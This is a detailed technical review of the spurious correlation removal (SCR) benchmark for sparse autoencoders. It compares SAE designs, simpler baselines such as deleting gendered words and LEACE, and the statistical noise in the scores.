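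TPP also misses the mixing that SCR was built to detect. TPP's classes are mutually exclusive, while every biography has both a gender and a profession. Suppose an SAE has one latent for female dentists and another for male dentists, but none for gender alone. Removing both would make the dentist probe fail without affecting the others, so the SAE would score well on TPP. In SCR, removing gender from a classifier that distinguishes dentists from another profession would require removing those same latents, which would also remove much of the information about profession.

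## What the test has said about different autoencoders

Researchers mostly use SCR to decide which kind of SAE is best. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs fairly clearly rank first and basic ReLU SAEs last. The order in between is much less clear, and Matryoshka SAEs do not lead on the smaller model in *SAEBench*.

### The 2024 comparisons

In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, taking the 50 top-ranked latents and filtering them with the language-model judge. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly beat Standard (basic ReLU) ones, as they did on TPP. Scores for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100.

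A peak in the middle is plausible, because very sparse SAEs have to combine concepts, while very dense ones can spread gender over more latents than the test removes. But the researchers also used a single peak as one of their sanity checks for the score, so it is weak evidence that this range of L0 is best. In their later web post on the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues see no clear relationship between SCR and L0, though the best scores generally occur at an L0 between 20 and 200.

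They also repeated the professor and nurse experiment from SHIFT on Pythia-70M, with SAEs in different parts of the model. The biased probe started with 59% accuracy on profession.

| SAEs used | Accuracy on profession after ablation |
|---|---|
| 16 Standard SAEs, at the embeddings and throughout layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Standard SAE, embeddings only | 86% |
| Standard SAEs, layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Standard SAEs, layers 3–4 | 81% |
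| Standard SAEs, main outputs of layers 3–4 | 79% |
| One TopK SAE, main output of layer 4 | 90% |

Karvonen and colleagues stress that one TopK SAE did better than 16 Standard SAEs. The count of 16 makes this result sound more impressive than it is, because a single Standard SAE at the embeddings reaches 86% and the other 15 add only two points. An embedding represents a word without its context, so the embedding SAE can only switch off particular words. The fairest comparison in the table is between the last two lines, where the SAEs read the same kind of activation late in the model. There, one TopK SAE scores 11 points higher than two Standard SAEs.

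Standard (ReLU) SAEs still came last on SCR after retraining, so that result does not seem to depend on the old training recipe. In December 2024 Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that many latents in the Standard SAEs of their first benchmark suite were dead, meaning that they never fired. After they changed the recipe, ReLU SAEs went from having less feature absorption than the newer designs to having the most.

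### Seven designs under the same conditions

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and p-annealing. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-annealing starts with the usual penalty on the sum of activations and gradually makes it closer to a count of active latents.

Each design came in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. The researchers trained them all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. These settings make 252 combinations, apparently with one SAE for each. This makes the comparison much cleaner than the one in 2024.

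On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and N = 20, the Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on SCR in the usual range of L0, and every other design beat the ReLU SAEs. The other five designs, all attempts to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, are hard to tell apart, and Karvonen and colleagues say this is often true on the benchmark's other measures too. The Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth of seven on reconstruction at L0 below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, so anyone choosing by the old plots of reconstruction against sparsity would have passed them over.

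Karvonen and colleagues put the lead of hierarchical designs at 30–40% on SCR and absorption. They do not specify which rival this refers to, or give a separate figure for each measure. The lead also depends on conditions:

- Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than the others.
- The lead is greatest at a width of 65,000 and may shrink or disappear in smaller SAEs.

Most of the rival designs get worse on SCR as they grow. At 65,000 latents, a Matryoshka SAE is therefore compared with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs that do worse on this task than their own smaller versions. Someone who only wanted to remove gender from a classifier could use a small TopK SAE, so it would be more useful to compare the Matryoshka SAE with each rival at its best width. The advantage of a large Matryoshka SAE is that it offers both good reconstruction, which improves with width, and a good SCR score.

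Each combination had only one training run, so the results do not show how much retraining the same SAE would change its score. The researchers advise comparing designs at several values of L0, so that one lucky score is not mistaken for an improvement. If a design leads at most of six sparsity levels, luck in training is unlikely to be the reason. But all six SAEs are tested with the same probes and texts, so a peculiarity in either would affect all six scores.

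### Why wider SAEs score lower

Karvonen and colleagues also found the decline with width, which they call inverse scaling, in SAEs they had not trained themselves. They scored Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In both models, reconstruction and automated interpretability ratings improved with width while SCR got worse.

One of the two explanations they consider is feature splitting, which would leave more of gender in place after SCR removes 20 latents. The Matryoshka design should resist this, because its innermost dictionary is too small to use forty latents for gender. If the latents that SCR removes come mostly from that inner dictionary, a large Matryoshka SAE behaves like a small SAE in this test. One could test this by checking which level each removed latent belongs to.

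The decline could instead come from the test itself, because SCR removes the same number of latents from every SAE. Removing 20 latents removes 0.5% of a dictionary of 4,000 but 0.03% of one of 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues reject this explanation because the non-hierarchical designs still did worse at the larger width when the number of latents removed, N, was varied from 5 to 500.

Their evidence is more mixed than this suggests. According to the caption of the relevant figure, which compares widths of 16,000 and 65,000, both ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs are among the designs that improve with width. ReLU SAEs are not hierarchical, so not all ordinary designs get worse as they widen. In the December 2024 version of the web post, Karvonen and colleagues had looked at TopK SAEs, taking each one's best score from N = 10, 50, 100 and 500. Small SAEs were clearly better at a fixed small N and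 low L0, but at larger N the researchers reported only that wider SAEs had no clear advantage.

The two explanations overlap, because the share of latents removed matters only if the number of gender latents grows with the dictionary, which is feature splitting. If a wide SAE had the same five gender latents as a narrow one, plus 50,000 latents for other things, removing those five would work equally well in both. A better question is whether removing more latents (a larger N) would restore the wide SAE's performance. It would if the wide SAE has only split gender across more latents that each represent gender alone, but not if those latents also carry information about profession.

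Chanin's scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs, one with four times as many latents as the other, suggest that both things happen:

| Removed from the narrower SAE | Score | Removed from the wider SAE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 20 | 0.263 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 100 | 0.364 |
| 50 (its best N) | 0.410 | 100 (its best N) | 0.364 |

With roughly the same share of latents removed from each SAE, as in the top two lines, the wider SAE does as well or better. So much of its poor performance at small N comes from splitting that a larger N can offset. But its best score is still lower than the narrower SAE's, which suggests that its gender latents are also less cleanly separated from profession. This comparison covers only two SAEs, and Chanin tested no N between 100 and 500, where the wider SAE might score higher.

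Undertraining could also explain the decline with width. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of every width on the same 500 million tokens, and they note that larger dictionaries may benefit from more. But undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained for much longer and their scores still fell as width increased.

### The missing lead on Pythia-160M

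On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the language model. SCR requires a model that represents gender, profession and similar concepts robustly, and one with 160 million parameters may not. They therefore base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, which they consider closer to real use.

This explanation doesn't fit the biographies well. Marks and colleagues' oracle probe reached 93.0% on profession with Pythia-70M, which is less than half the size of Pythia-160M. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports scores averaging 0.49 over the four biography pairs at N = 20 for an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, which would be impossible if the model hardly represented the concepts. The explanation is more plausible for the Amazon reviews, since probes on Pythia-70M were bad at identifying product categories.

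Feature splitting does not easily explain the difference either. An SAE with 65,000 latents has 85 latents per dimension of Pythia-160M's activations and 28 per dimension of Gemma-2-2B's. If splitting depends on the dictionary's size relative to the model, it should be worse on Pythia, and the Matryoshka design should help more there.

The results may depend on which concept is removed. In 2024 the researchers removed gender on Pythia-70M but profession on Gemma-2-2B. An ordinary SAE may handle the few common words for gender well enough. The vocabulary of a profession has levels, from medicine in general down to particular treatments, which a Matryoshka SAE is designed to capture. This would explain the pattern if *SAEBench* also removed profession on Gemma, but its appendix lists gender as the spurious attribute. Scores for each pair and each direction of removal, on both models, would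 show whether the concept explains the difference.

So far, the finding that Matryoshka SAEs are best at SCR is based on one language model. The Gemma-2-9B results can't show whether it holds for a second model, because the Gemma Scope SAEs are all JumpReLU SAEs.

### SCR as evidence for new training methods

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use SCR to argue for a new way of training SAEs. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for latents whose decoder directions are too similar, on the theory that absorption and merged concepts both produce overlapping directions. They trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and L0 between 25 and 130, which is close to the main setting of *SAEBench*. They report 65% less absorption and a 6% improvement on SCR compared with traditional SAEs. The abstract gives no N or margin of error for the 6%.

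The 6% figure is hard to reconcile with the 30–40% lead of the Matryoshka SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also write that their SAE outperforms the other designs they tested on SCR, which include Matryoshka. If their SAE is only 6% better than a traditional one, the Matryoshka SAE's lead over the traditional one must be below 6%. The two results are closer if "6%" means 0.06 on the scale of the score, since that would be a relative gain of 20% for an SAE that scores 0.3. Otherwise, the Matryoshka advantage differs greatly between two similar experiments.

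A method can also improve SCR scores at only some sparsity levels. In a standard SAE, the encoder weights that detect a concept can point in quite a different direction from the decoder weights that write it back. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder weights to equal one. In SCR tests at a width of 65,000, this method beat the baseline at every L0 on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, the baseline was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and the new method was better above that.

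Much of the gain on Gemma therefore lies outside the range where SAEs usually do best on SCR. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective about which latents it activates. Their result suggests the opposite, since a higher L0 means more active latents and less selection. They present the scores in a plot and do not state N or the number of training seeds for this test, so it's hard to judge how much the small differences mean.

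Gadgil and colleagues give much more detail. They combine eight SAEs into an ensemble in two ways. In "naive bagging", they train eight SAEs from different random starting weights and average the outputs. In "boosting", each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed, and the outputs add up. For comparison they also trained an "expanded" SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble and an L0 close to that of the boosted one, so a gain from boosting can't simply come from having more latents. They removed 20 gender latents and averaged over five runs:

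| Model and method | Professor / nurse | Architect / journalist | Surgeon / psychologist | Attorney / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, single SAE | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-70M, expanded | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Pythia-70M, bagging | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Pythia-70M, boosting | **0.066** | **0.013** | **0.045** | **0.029** |
| Pythia-160M, single SAE | 0.626 | 0.485 | 0.543 | 0.318 |
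| Pythia-160M, expanded | 0.559 | 0.703 | 0.729 | 0.358 |
| Pythia-160M, bagging | 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.709 | **0.414** |
| Pythia-160M, boosting | **0.778** | **0.802** | **0.746** | 0.341 |
| Gemma-2-2B, single SAE | 0.406 | −0.391 | 0.206 | −0.126 |
| Gemma-2-2B, expanded | 0.154 | −0.339 | 0.291 | −0.252 |
| Gemma-2-2B, bagging | 0.415 | **−0.259** | 0.121 | −0.099 |
| Gemma-2-2B, boosting | **0.594** | −0.528 | **0.415** | **0.237** |

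Boosting beats the expanded SAE in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in three of those ten, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The table also shows that a ranking can mean little without the scores behind it. On Pythia-70M, boosting ranks first on every pair, but all four methods fail at the task, with scores so low that the classifier remains almost as biased as before. If the biased probe is 31 points less accurate than the oracle, as it was for Marks and colleagues, the gain from 0.047 to 0.066 adds about 0.6 points of accuracy.

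On Gemma-2-2B, removing gender latents made the architect and journalist classifier worse with every method, and most of all with boosting. The probe is a likely cause, because in the 2024 paper the biased probe for this pair on Gemma already relied mostly on profession. If Gadgil and colleagues' probe was similar, it had little gender bias to remove, and even modest damage to its use of profession would produce a large negative score.

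Gadgil and colleagues expected bagging to do poorly because eight similar SAEs contain up to eight copies of each gender latent, and removing 20 latents leaves most of the copies in place. The Pythia-70M results fit this expectation, but on Pythia-160M bagging beats the single SAE on all four pairs, even though its TPP score on that model fell from 0.264 to 0.016, as one would expect if the ablation removed very little. A possible explanation is that gender barely outweighs profession in most conflicting cases. Removing a fraction of the gender signal would then be enough to change the probe's answers, and would harm profession less than a heavier ablation.

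These results bear on the effect of width too. The expanded SAE has eight times as many latents as the single one. It does worse on average on Gemma-2-2B but better on both Pythia models, so inverse scaling may be as specific to Gemma as the Matryoshka lead. (The expanded SAE also has a higher L0, which could account for some of the difference.)

Other papers draw conclusions that SCR can't support. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports "consistent improvements or comparable performance" on SCR at all sparsity levels, and infers that the SAE's features are less prone to spurious correlations. But SCR's spurious correlation is in the probe's training data, which isn't used to train the SAE, so a high score doesn't show whether the SAE itself has learned misleading associations.

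Comparing SAEs at the same N can also be unfair when a new design changes what a latent is. *AbsTopK* (2025), which includes SCR among its evaluations, introduces an SAE whose latents can take negative as well as positive values. One latent can then be positive for women and negative for men, where an ordinary SAE needs two. Zeroing 20 such latents could therefore remove as much as zeroing 40 ordinary ones. Zero is also the natural midpoint for these latents, so the ablation is less likely to shift all the probe's outputs in one direction. Such an SAE could score higher without separating gender from profession any better.

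In November 2026, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* applied SCR to Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with N from 2 to 100. The paper studies what happens inside a language model that trains on generated text, so the model changes as well as the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of their measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. If each version of the model gets its own biased probe, the probes can rely on different mixtures of cues, and the scores can differ even if the SAEs separate the concepts equally well.

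## Whether simpler methods do as well

SCR compares SAEs with one another, so even a high score does not show that an SAE is needed to remove gender from a profession classifier. For the biographies, an SAE is not needed, since *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, matches SHIFT's accuracy by deleting words like "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the texts.

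### Deleting the gendered words

The post's author deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a linear probe on the ambiguous set as usual. The table below compares the results with those Marks, Rager and colleagues reported for SHIFT, and with those from the post's partial versions of SHIFT. All figures are percentages on the balanced set for Pythia-70M.

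| Method | Layer of the probe | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased probe | 4 | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, 10 embedding latents only | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| SHIFT, 45 other latents only | 4 | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT, all 55 latents | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, all 55 latents, with retraining | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5 | not given |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
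| Oracle | 4 | 93.0 | 91.9 |

The fair comparison for deletion is SHIFT with retraining, because both methods fit a new probe after removing the cue. With the probe at layer 1, deletion is within a point of SHIFT both overall and in the worst group, and it doesn't require SAEs or a person to read 67 latents.

But at layer 4, deletion is 6.6 points behind SHIFT. A likely reason is that first names and words like "husband" are still in the text, and the model has more layers in which to infer gender from them. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that gender information similarly remained in their own scrubbed biographies. So SHIFT seems to remove something that this short word list misses. Someone with only the ambiguous set would also have trouble choosing layer 1 over layer 4, since probes at both layers probably fit that set almost perfectly. But a longer word list might close the gap, and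 it would still take far less work than SHIFT.

The post also reports probes trained directly on the word embeddings of another model, before any of its layers have run. The oracle probe reached 89% on profession, while a probe trained on the ambiguous set with the gendered words deleted reached 92.7%. A debiased probe should not beat the oracle by almost four points, and the post notes that this happened with one particular random seed, so differences of a point or two in these results mean little.

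A probe on averaged embeddings can only count words. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$, its output is

$$w \cdot \bar{x} + b = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot e_t$$

so each word adds a fixed amount wherever it stands and whatever surrounds it. Telling nurses from professors evidently takes little more than that. An appendix to *SAEBench* points the same way for a wider set of tasks, including professions, product categories and programming languages. Linear probes on Pythia-1B were 94% accurate, and Karvonen and colleagues still got 84% from a copy of the model with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, but its activations do depend on which words are in the text.

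### Embedding latents and later latents

Removing an embedding latent subtracts a fixed vector from particular words, which is a milder form of deleting those words. On Pythia, removing ten such latents raises accuracy on profession by 23.7 points before retraining, compared with 26.6 points for SHIFT as a whole. Similarly, in a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the embedding SAE alone did nearly as well as all 16 SAEs.

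Ablating the other 45 latents alone raises accuracy by about 22 points, so ablating either group must remove largely the same information. If the two groups carried different information, their gains would add up to far more than 26.6 points. The later latents most probably fire because "she" is in the text, so ablating either the earlier latents or the later ones blocks the same signal.

For this reason, results from the later layers are weaker evidence for SHIFT than they look. In the 2024 paper, a single TopK SAE at layer 4 did better than the embedding SAE, and on Gemma-2-2B SHIFT matched the oracle after retraining without any embedding latents. These results show that SHIFT does not need embedding latents, but not that it can remove a cue more abstract than a set of words, because the cue was available as words in all of these experiments.

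The worst-group accuracy of 58.5% without embedding latents is also ambiguous. Overall accuracy is 84%, so the other three groups must average about 92.5%. Leftover gender information or a shifted threshold could cause this gap, and the post does not report the accuracy on gender, which would help to tell the two apart.

The post concludes only that the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT or any similar method. An SAE that had learned only latents for individual words would still have done well on it.

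### What Marks concedes

Samuel Marks replied in the comments that he agrees with the main criticism. He distinguishes between testing whether a method works as intended and testing whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT might have left so much gender information in the activations that a retrained classifier would pick it up again. That did not happen, so SHIFT worked as intended, but it does not beat simpler methods on this dataset.

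Marks also warns against defending SHIFT by arguing that word deletion will obviously fail on harder cues while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail. If SHIFT worked here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it may fail in the same cases as deletion. Marks regards the later-layer results as very weak evidence that SHIFT would hold up in those cases. He would rather run both methods on other tasks, and suggests the Amazon reviews, where the cue is sentiment. Sentiment is a better test because no short list of words covers it. For example, deleting "great" and "terrible" would leave phrases like "broke after two days", which still convey a negative opinion.

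Marks also commented that SHIFT can expose a spurious correlation nobody had noticed. Deletion can't do this, because someone has to know which words to delete. But a simpler method could also find such a cue, without an SAE. Anyone could train a biased probe on the embeddings, calculate $w \cdot e$ for every word in the vocabulary, and look at the highest-scoring words. "She" would presumably be among them, alongside "nurse", and a person could then judge the words much as SHIFT has people judge latents. This would work only for cues that single words carry, but those are the cues on which SHIFT has succeeded so far.

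Marks does not put much weight on discovery, and he writes in another comment that he is unsure whether interpretability helps to discover spurious correlations. The original experiment impressed him because it showed that one could remove a known cue without labelled data that isolates it. The only other technique he knew of that could do this was concept bottleneck probing, but word deletion can do it too. He says the success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks, but does not weaken the conceptual argument that interpretability could solve a problem that most methods can't attempt.

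The case for SHIFT depends on how often balanced data is hard to get. A team with time to train SAEs and interpret their latents could often use that time to collect biographies of male nurses instead. SHIFT is worth the effort only when the team can't get such data, for example because overseers cannot label the relevant cases reliably.

### Erasing gender with labels

SCR uses gender labels to help choose latents, but SHIFT does not. Someone with those labels can also remove gender from the activations directly, which researchers call concept erasure.

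Among the earlier methods that Karvonen and colleagues list in the 2024 paper is iterative nullspace projection, from 2020. One trains a linear classifier to predict gender, takes its weight vector $v$, and removes the part of every activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \frac{v \cdot x}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

Other directions may still encode some information about gender, so one trains a new gender classifier on the edited activations and repeats the removal until the classifier does no better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension of the activations, along with any other information it encodes.

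LEACE, from 2023, does the job in one step. Let $\mu$ be the average of all activations, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $\delta$ the average for women minus the average for men. For an attribute with two values, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction measures how far an activation lies towards the women's side, on a scale where the averages for women and men are 1 apart. Subtracting that multiple of $\delta$ therefore makes the two averages equal. Every linear classifier then gives the same average output for both genders, and a logistic regression fitted to the same data can predict gender no better than it could without the activations. LEACE changes the activations less, measured by squared distance, than any other linear edit that achieves this.

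LEACE's formula resembles SAE ablation, $x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$, since both subtract something from the activation. LEACE uses one direction, calculated from labels, while an SAE learns its directions without labels. The test either removes an SAE latent completely or leaves it unchanged.

LEACE also leaves the overall average $\mu$ unchanged, which avoids the shifted threshold that zero-ablation can cause. In the earlier example with three latents, applying LEACE to equal numbers of the four groups has the same effect as setting the "she" latent to its average, which gave the right profession every time.

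LEACE cannot do what SHIFT does, however, because the women in the ambiguous set are the nurses. This means $\delta$ contains profession as well as gender, and LEACE would erase both. In the three-latent example, every training biography would end up with the same activation, so a new probe could not learn to distinguish the professions.

This makes LEACE a natural upper bound for SCR, though not a fair comparison for SHIFT. The bound is on how completely a linear edit can remove gender, but an SAE could still score higher than LEACE, because SCR keeps the biased probe and the SAE could by chance remove something else that was causing that probe's errors. LEACE may also remove some information about profession if gender and profession overlap in the activations.

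Karvonen and colleagues give no SCR result for either erasure method in the 2024 paper. They say there that they want to measure SAE progress, not improve on concept erasure. In *SAEBench*, they write that baselines outperform SAEs on several of the suite's tasks and refer readers to Appendix D. The appendix includes a baseline comparison for RAVEL, where a supervised intervention scores 0.87. For SCR, it describes only the oracle probe, which defines a score of 1.

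The charts in *SAEBench* also include principal component analysis, which Karvonen and colleagues fitted to 200 million activations and scored as if each component were a latent. This is a baseline for unsupervised learning without sparsity, and it gives little indication of how well a method that uses labels would do.

A LEACE score would be useful even if everyone expects LEACE to beat the SAEs, because an SCR score of 1 may be out of reach without retraining. A score of 0.5 for the best SAE on some pair of professions would be close to the limit of what removal can achieve if LEACE scored 0.6, but poor if LEACE scored 0.95.

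### SAEs against ordinary classifiers

The biographies are one dataset, and SAEs might do better on others. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on small sets of SAE latents and compared them with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

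One study tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods improves results. For each of 113 datasets, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Under ordinary conditions, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 datasets, and including SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. Including them also didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, logistic regression also performed better than SAE probes when the test texts differed from the training texts.

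One experiment in the paper resembles SHIFT. On three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight most relevant latents, had one language model describe them, and had another rank them by relevance to the task, with latents that looked spurious at the bottom. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Keeping only the top latent instead of all eight raised the AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. (On the third, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which would make sense only if the AUC had fallen.)

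These gains are small compared with what the probes had lost, so spurious latents were not the main problem. The researchers traced one failure to a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when they translated the English texts into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Latents that work only in English could also undermine SHIFT, because a person who removes every latent that seems to be about gender may remove gender information only for English text.

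SAEs can help find spurious cues, but Kantamneni and colleagues found one both with an SAE and with a simpler method. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one SAE latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82 and fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most to punctuation.

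They still see one advantage for SAEs here. A plain classifier gives a single direction that mixes everything it relies on, while an SAE splits this direction into parts one can examine separately. SHIFT depends on this split, because removing only the punctuation cue requires knowing which part of the direction is punctuation.

Weak baselines can hide results like these. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use every token in a text but limited the baseline to the last one, the SAE probe beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When they let the baseline use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

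Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results for SAEs in 2025. Linear probes did well at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and SAE-based probes did much worse. A member of the team told Marks that the size of the gap suggests SAEs have not found the right concepts, though this was only one of several failures that changed the team's view.

Marks disagrees about what such experiments test. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because nothing guarantees that a classifier does better by relying on a few concepts. On this view, the results are evidence against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. He thinks a fairer test is to have a person choose which latents a classifier may use, as in SHIFT. The pruning experiment was similar but used a language model instead of a person, and its gains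 were modest.

### A poor tool can still be a good ruler

SCR may still be a good measure of SAEs even if a simpler method outperforms them on the task. Suppose three SAEs raise a classifier's accuracy from 62% to 70%, 80% and 88%, while deleting words raises it to 94%. Deleting words is the better method for that job, but SCR may still have ranked the three SAEs correctly, and that ranking would be useful to someone who wants SAEs for other purposes.

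SAEs that have learned little can also score high. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. In one version the decoder directions stayed fixed, and in another the encoder directions did. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If a benchmark measures what an SAE has learned, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these.

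On Gemma-2-2B, fully trained SAEs often did no better than simpler baselines. With an L0 of 225, an SAE with random decoder directions scored 0.70 on sparse probing, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match any concept by chance. On RAVEL, which tests edits to facts such as the country a city is in, the soft-frozen SAEs scored up to 0.78 and the trained ones 0.72 to 0.74.

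The soft-frozen result is less serious than it sounds, because these SAEs could still learn a good deal. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, but a decoder direction that starts there can turn by 37 degrees and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. The SAEs with fully random decoder directions are the stricter control, and they scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL. RAVEL scores therefore do reflect learning, while sparse probing scores hardly do.

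Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Their four main comparisons are reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and RAVEL, so they don't show how SCR or TPP would fare. There is some reason to expect SCR to do better than sparse probing, because when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, its SCR score fell to about zero while its sparse probing score barely moved. But a shuffled decoder is easier to detect than a random one that the encoder has had 500 million tokens to adapt to. Running SCR on the frozen SAEs would be informative and take little compute.

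The success of word deletion limits what SCR can show about SAEs. If deleting a list of pronouns is enough to repair the classifier, then the biography pairs mostly measure how cleanly an SAE represents gendered words when gender is the cue to remove. Even a correct ranking of SAEs on that ability could reveal little about how they represent anything that takes more than a word to express. The review pairs are less open to this objection, so it would help if researchers reported the biography and review scores separately. An SAE design that leads only on the biographies may just have better latents for gendered words such as "she".

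## Whether the score tracks the quality of the features

A benchmark score should rise when an SAE gets better, even if nobody would use an SAE for the task itself. In May 2026, Chanin tested whether six of the *SAEBench* evaluations, including SCR and TPP, meet this standard. He repeated each evaluation on the same SAE, tracked the scores of several SAEs during training, and compared scores with true quality on synthetic data. He advises against using either SCR or TPP. The evidence supports this advice for TPP, and for SCR with 50 or more latents removed. It is more mixed for SCR with 10 or 20 latents removed, which is how researchers mostly use it.

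### Repeating the test on one SAE

Chanin ran every evaluation five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, using a different random seed each time. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in its scores is noise in the evaluation. The last column of the table below gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs that you can reliably detect with one run of each. Chanin gives some of these values, and the others follow from his formula.

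| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 50 | 0.349 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |

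To derive the threshold, suppose that two SAEs are equally good and that one run of each gives scores differing by $\Delta$. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\Delta$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known, chance alone would push $|\Delta|$ above $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time. But Chanin has only an estimate $s$ from five runs, which could easily be too low. He therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

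$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula for $S$ runs is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, which gives $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. (He states these as roughly $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't match his formula.) For SCR at N = 10, the threshold falls from 0.031 to about 0.018 with three runs and 0.012 with five.

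By this standard, the lead of Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B is too large to be evaluation noise, since 30–40% over a score of 0.26 is 0.08 to 0.10. One reading of the OrtSAE result is a relative gain of 6%, which would be only 0.016, too little for a single run to establish. The baseline's slight advantage over Brzozowski and Chung's method at low L0 could also be noise.

The threshold applies to an average over all eight class pairs, so it is too lenient for single pairs. If the noise is independent between pairs, the standard deviation for one pair is about $\sqrt{8}$ times as large, or 0.023, and the threshold is about 0.033 even when five runs are averaged. Gadgil and colleagues averaged five runs, and boosting beat a single SAE by far more than that on Gemma's professor and nurse pair (0.594 versus 0.406).

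The threshold has two other problems. It assumes that the two SAEs have independent seeds, but within one study they usually share the same texts and probes, so some of the noise cancels when the scores are subtracted. This can make the threshold too high. The threshold also ignores variation between training runs, which can make it too low. A researcher who claims that a design is better needs to show that the difference persists when the SAEs are retrained as well as retested.

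Noise also varies between SAEs. At N = 10, the standard deviation of SCR is 0.005 for an SAE on GPT-2 Small and 0.009 for the smaller Gemma Scope SAE. At N = 500, it rises to 0.060 for the GPT-2 Small SAE, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.24, more than that SAE's score of 0.222.

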